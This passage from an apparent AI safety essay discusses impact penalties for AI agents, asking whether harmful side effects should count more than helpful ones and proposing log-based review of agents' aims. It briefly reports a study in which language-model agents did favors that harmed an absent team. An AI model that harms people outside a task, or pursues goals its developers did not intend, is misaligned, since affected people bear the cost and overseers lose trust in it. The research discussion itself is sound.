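| Losses penalized, gains rewarded | 6 | 14 |

These scores matter when the agent has an alternative, such as a plan that earns 8 points and has no side effects. With no penalty, the agent chooses the original plan even when it does harm. With the symmetric penalty, it switches to the alternative in both cases. When the side effect is beneficial, it therefore gives up 2 points to avoid improving the environment. With the losses-only penalty, it switches only when the original plan does harm.

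A smaller λ doesn't solve this. Under the symmetric penalty, the original plan scores 10 − 4λ whether the value falls or rises. If λ is above 0.5, the agent gives up the helpful plan, and if λ is below 0.5, it carries out the harmful one. No single λ gives the right choice in both cases, which is the same difficulty as with the chemical plant.

A designer could also penalize harm by more than its size. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, propose a measure that allows this. They compare how well off a person is with how well off she would have been if the agent had taken a default action. Harm is the expected shortfall, counting only cases in which she would have been better off under the default, and benefit is the expected improvement in the other cases. The agent then maximizes:

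utility − (harm aversion × harm)

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, so an agent that considers only survival is indifferent between them. But half of the patients the second treatment kills would have lived without it, so its harm is 0.1, while the first treatment's is 0. With a harm aversion of 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7, so the agent chooses the first, as they say doctors would.

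This is a published example of weighing harm more heavily than benefit, but it is based on medical ethics, not on how people use the word "intentionally". The measured harm also depends on whose utility the agent considers. If the user is the chairman and he doesn't care about the environment, his program causes no harm by this measure. The designer would have to include the interests of everyone else affected.

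Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that minimizing counterfactual harm can rank options in a circle. They describe three options for a patient with latent tuberculosis:

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have latent tuberculosis.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured, with some side effects, and half develop a form that resists even strong drugs.
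- With weak antibiotics, one-sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a form that resists weak drugs.

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever the new one is at least as likely to leave a patient better off as worse off. She will switch from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would.

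This rule counts the patients who do worse without measuring how much worse they do. Richens and colleagues' measure includes the size of the harm. If the default stays fixed, each option gets a single score, so the ranking can't be circular. The choice of default still matters a great deal. On the simple scale that Sawant and Stensrud use, all three options have the same expected utility, so with any harm aversion above zero, whichever option is the default beats the other two. Extra weight on harm therefore favors leaving things as they are, which the designer may or may not want.

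### Why survey percentages can't serve as weights

A designer who wants extra weight on harm has to choose a number, and studies of the side-effect effect don't provide a consistent one. In the chairman experiment, 82% of people called the harm intentional and 23% the help, which would make harm count 3.6 times as much. The German survey would give a ratio of 12, and the average human ratings that Raimondi and colleagues cite would give 1.7. The survey used a yes-or-no question and the ratings used a scale, but the importance of harm to the environment doesn't depend on which format researchers choose.

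The percentages also measure the wrong thing, because they count the people who give an answer rather than the amount of damage. 82% could agree about an oil spill whether it was small or large. A penalty based on the intentionality ratings in Oda's experiment would be about the same however many soldiers died. The survey of household-robot users has a similar limit, since it measures how many people would accept a side effect rather than how much any of them would give up to avoid it.

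Trade-off questions are a better source. *A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) asks how much of a treatment's main benefit someone would sacrifice to avoid a harmful side effect, or to gain a helpful one. If an athlete would give up a benefit worth 1 point to avoid gut discomfort, and 30% of athletes experience it, the discomfort lowers the treatment's value by 0.3 points. Researchers could ask both questions about side effects of the same size and see whether people weigh the bad ones more heavily. The framework doesn't use this calculation for catastrophic risks such as death, which may be unacceptable whatever the benefit.

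What people say can differ from what they would pay, and an AI agent's statements can likewise differ from its actions. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures how much fuel language-model agents will spend to avoid killing animals, and treats this separately from their statements about animals.

### The case for an asymmetric measure

The most direct argument for copying the human asymmetry has three premises:

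1. Side-effect penalties exist to prevent what people would object to.
2. People object to harmful side effects far more than they give credit for helpful ones.
3. If an agent is more lenient towards harm than people expect, they will stop trusting it.

The first premise appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which describes avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to others and adds that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." The second and third premises are inferences from the experiments on people, though the third has some support from evidence that people judge AIs in general by one AI's wrongdoing.

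The second premise is safer if it rests on blame rather than on judgments of intentionality. Calling a side effect intentional isn't the same as objecting to it, as the autistic participants who read about the uglier city showed. Even for blame and praise, the asymmetry can change, as it did in Utikal and Fischbacher's game.

A larger problem is that the premises don't imply an asymmetric penalty. In the worked example, the symmetric and losses-only penalties both leave the harmful plan with 6 points, so they are equally strict about harm and differ only in how they score the helpful plan. The third premise gives designers a reason not to reduce the penalty for harm, but no reason to reduce the penalty for help.

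Nobody objects to an improvement, which is a reason to weigh harm and benefit differently. Lindner and colleagues make a similar argument. If an agent at a chemical plant finds a way to remove carbon dioxide from the air at no cost, it should do so, but an impact penalty would discourage it. They admit that very good surprises may be rare. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) goes further and introduces a penalty that counts only losses, averaging the negative changes across several value functions.

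Giving the agent points for helpful side effects, as in the last row of the worked example, calls for caution because it gives the agent a new goal. By Ward and colleagues' test, an agent that chose a plan partly for the environmental points could intend the improvement, which would then no longer be a side effect. People's reluctance to praise the helpful chairman is a weaker reason for caution, because it concerns how much credit he deserves, and a cleaner river is worth the same whoever gets the credit.

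Penalizing only harm can still reduce help. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents could do favors for one another that sometimes harmed an absent team. When the researchers penalized the harmful favors, the share of favors in trap cases that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. But the agents also did fewer favors overall (70.5%, down from 77.5%), and the agents that asked for favors succeeded less often. Automatic feedback about the errors a change had caused seemed instead to help agents find safer ways to do the same favors.

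### The case against

An impact measure that weighs harm and benefit differently has to distinguish good changes from bad ones, and impact measures were appealing partly because they might not need to do this. *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* quotes Turner's hope for a safeguard that works "without assuming anything about the objective", though its author is skeptical. If designers could reliably specify which changes are good, they could put that directly into the agent's reward and would need a penalty much less.

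However, a symmetric measure can't avoid values entirely. On the AI risk podcast AXRP (2021), host Daniel Filan suggested that deliberately steering a hurricane into a city should count as a side effect, and asked what separates it from other changes in the weather except that we care about it. Victoria Krakovna replied that a measure probably can't be both independent of human values and useful, a point she credited to Rohin Shah. Lindner and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about existing measures. So the objection is about how much the designer has to know, since it takes less knowledge to say that rivers matter than to say whether each possible change to a river is an improvement. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that agents could learn from human feedback how much weight to give each state.

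A second objection can be inferred from the dispute about the side-effect effect. If the wish to blame distorts people's judgments, a measure fitted to those judgments would be distorted in the same way. An agent using the measure might then reject a slightly harmful plan because it looks callous and choose a more harmful one that doesn't.

Differences between groups raise another difficulty, though this is also an inference. The asymmetry was weaker among first-generation immigrants in the German survey, and the Chinese students in Liao and colleagues' experiment judged environmental harm differently depending on how much they cared about the environment. An agent that works for the public would have to use somebody's norms, and averaging everyone's norms might produce a set that suits nobody. A symmetric measure avoids part of this problem, because people who disagree about whether a new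 road is good can still agree that it is a big change.

The strongest objection to penalizing only losses is that large welcome changes can be dangerous too. Turner and colleagues have published a version of this objection in their argument about the off switch. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* likewise suggests penalizing influence, so that agents stay out of positions from which they could easily cause side effects. It also points out that our environment is already fairly good by our standards, so a random change is more likely to be very bad than very good. If an agent predicts an enormous improvement, its prediction may well be wrong, and a losses-only penalty would not apply to the plan.

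Designers could partly address this objection by penalizing every loss but only the part of a gain above some limit. With a limit of 5, the helpful plan in the worked example would keep its 10 points, while a plan with an expected improvement of 400 would lose 395. The limit would be somewhat arbitrary, and an agent might get around it by making many small changes. But it would allow ordinary helpful side effects while still discouraging very large changes.

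How much these objections matter depends on what the measure is for. *four ways an impact measure could help alignment* distinguishes, among other uses, restraining an agent whose objective is roughly right from testing an AI that might be extremely dangerous. A symmetric penalty is only a small drawback in a test, where nobody needs the helpful side effects, but the lost benefits would add up for an assistant that people use every day.

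### Measuring change and judging responsibility separately

A designer could have the impact measure record only how much changed, whether for better or worse, and let people decide separately whether the change was good and who is responsible for it. The parts of this proposal have been published, but combining them to address the side-effect effect is an inference.

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) shows that blame and intention can be defined separately. Its definition of how blameworthy an agent is for an outcome leaves out intention. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy by this definition for the one death that results, even though he didn't intend it. Ward and colleagues built their own definition of intention partly to correct problems with the paper's definition.

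Consider again an AI agent that deletes a folder to free up storage space, knowing that this will slow down or speed up a colleague's work. The review could go like this:

1. The impact measure reports how much the colleague's working time changed, without deciding whether that matters.
2. The agent's log shows whether it predicted the change.
3. Developers rerun the task in a copy of the system where the colleague's work will slow down anyway. If the agent still deletes the folder, slowing the colleague down wasn't its aim.
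4. The people affected say whether the change was good or bad and whether the agent should have avoided it.

Whether the outcome is good or bad is considered only at the last step, where people with different norms can disagree openly. If a language model does the reviewing, its answers could reintroduce the asymmetry, so the developer should ask it what the agent predicted and aimed at, rather than whether the agent acted "intentionally".

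Judging responsibility afterwards neither repairs a harm nor recovers the benefits that a symmetric penalty discourages. Lindner and colleagues suggest a change that would help with both. Instead of reducing the agent's reward, a high impact score could prompt the agent to ask its designer for feedback. In the worked example, the agent would report that its plan will change the environmental value by 4. The designer would reject the harmful version and approve the helpful one, so the measure itself wouldn't need to distinguish harm from benefit.

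Asking the designer to approve changes depends on the agent describing the effects accurately and on people having time to answer. If the agent asks about every small change, the designer will soon approve everything without reading it. So the scheme works best when large changes are rare, and it would need a fallback for the many small ones, such as a penalty that counts only losses.

### What each explanation of the effect implies

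The implications in this table are all inferences, because psychologists and philosophers didn't develop their explanations of the side-effect effect with AI penalties in mind.

| Explanation of the asymmetry | What it implies for an impact measure |
|---|---|
| The wish to blame distorts people's judgment | Copying their judgments of intentionality would copy an error |
| People avoid seeming to excuse the agent, or use "intentionally" in two senses | The asymmetry is about a word, so it says nothing about how much harm should count |
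| People see a worse attitude in the agent who does harm | Developers should test what the agent is aiming at, and leave the penalty alone |
| People compare the agent with a norm | The measure would need to know the norms, which don't always match harm and benefit |
| Missing a harmful intention is the costlier mistake | Extra caution about harm makes sense where missed harms really do cost more |

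Only the last two explanations, norms and error management, give a designer a reason to build an asymmetry into the penalty, and neither supports simply copying the human one. If norms explain the effect, a measure that copied it would penalize an agent that harmlessly broke an arbitrary rule more than one that followed it. It would also penalize the executive who broke the Nazi law more than the one who obeyed it, which few designers would want. If error management explains the effect, the right weight depends on how bad each kind of mistake is in the agent's own setting. A household robot and a system that controls a power grid would need different weights, even if people judged their side effects in the same way.

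Someone who rejects the asymmetry in human judgments need not penalize harm and benefit equally. Even if the majority is wrong that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, the environment is still worse off in one story and better off in the other, which is reason enough to prevent the harm and not the benefit.

Uttich and Lombrozo propose that breaking a norm reveals more about someone's mind than following one. This idea is more useful for reviewing agents than for penalizing them. A reviewer with thousands of logs and little time could start with the side effects that broke a rule, including the harmless ones, because those are the most likely to show that the agent is pursuing a goal its developers didn't intend.
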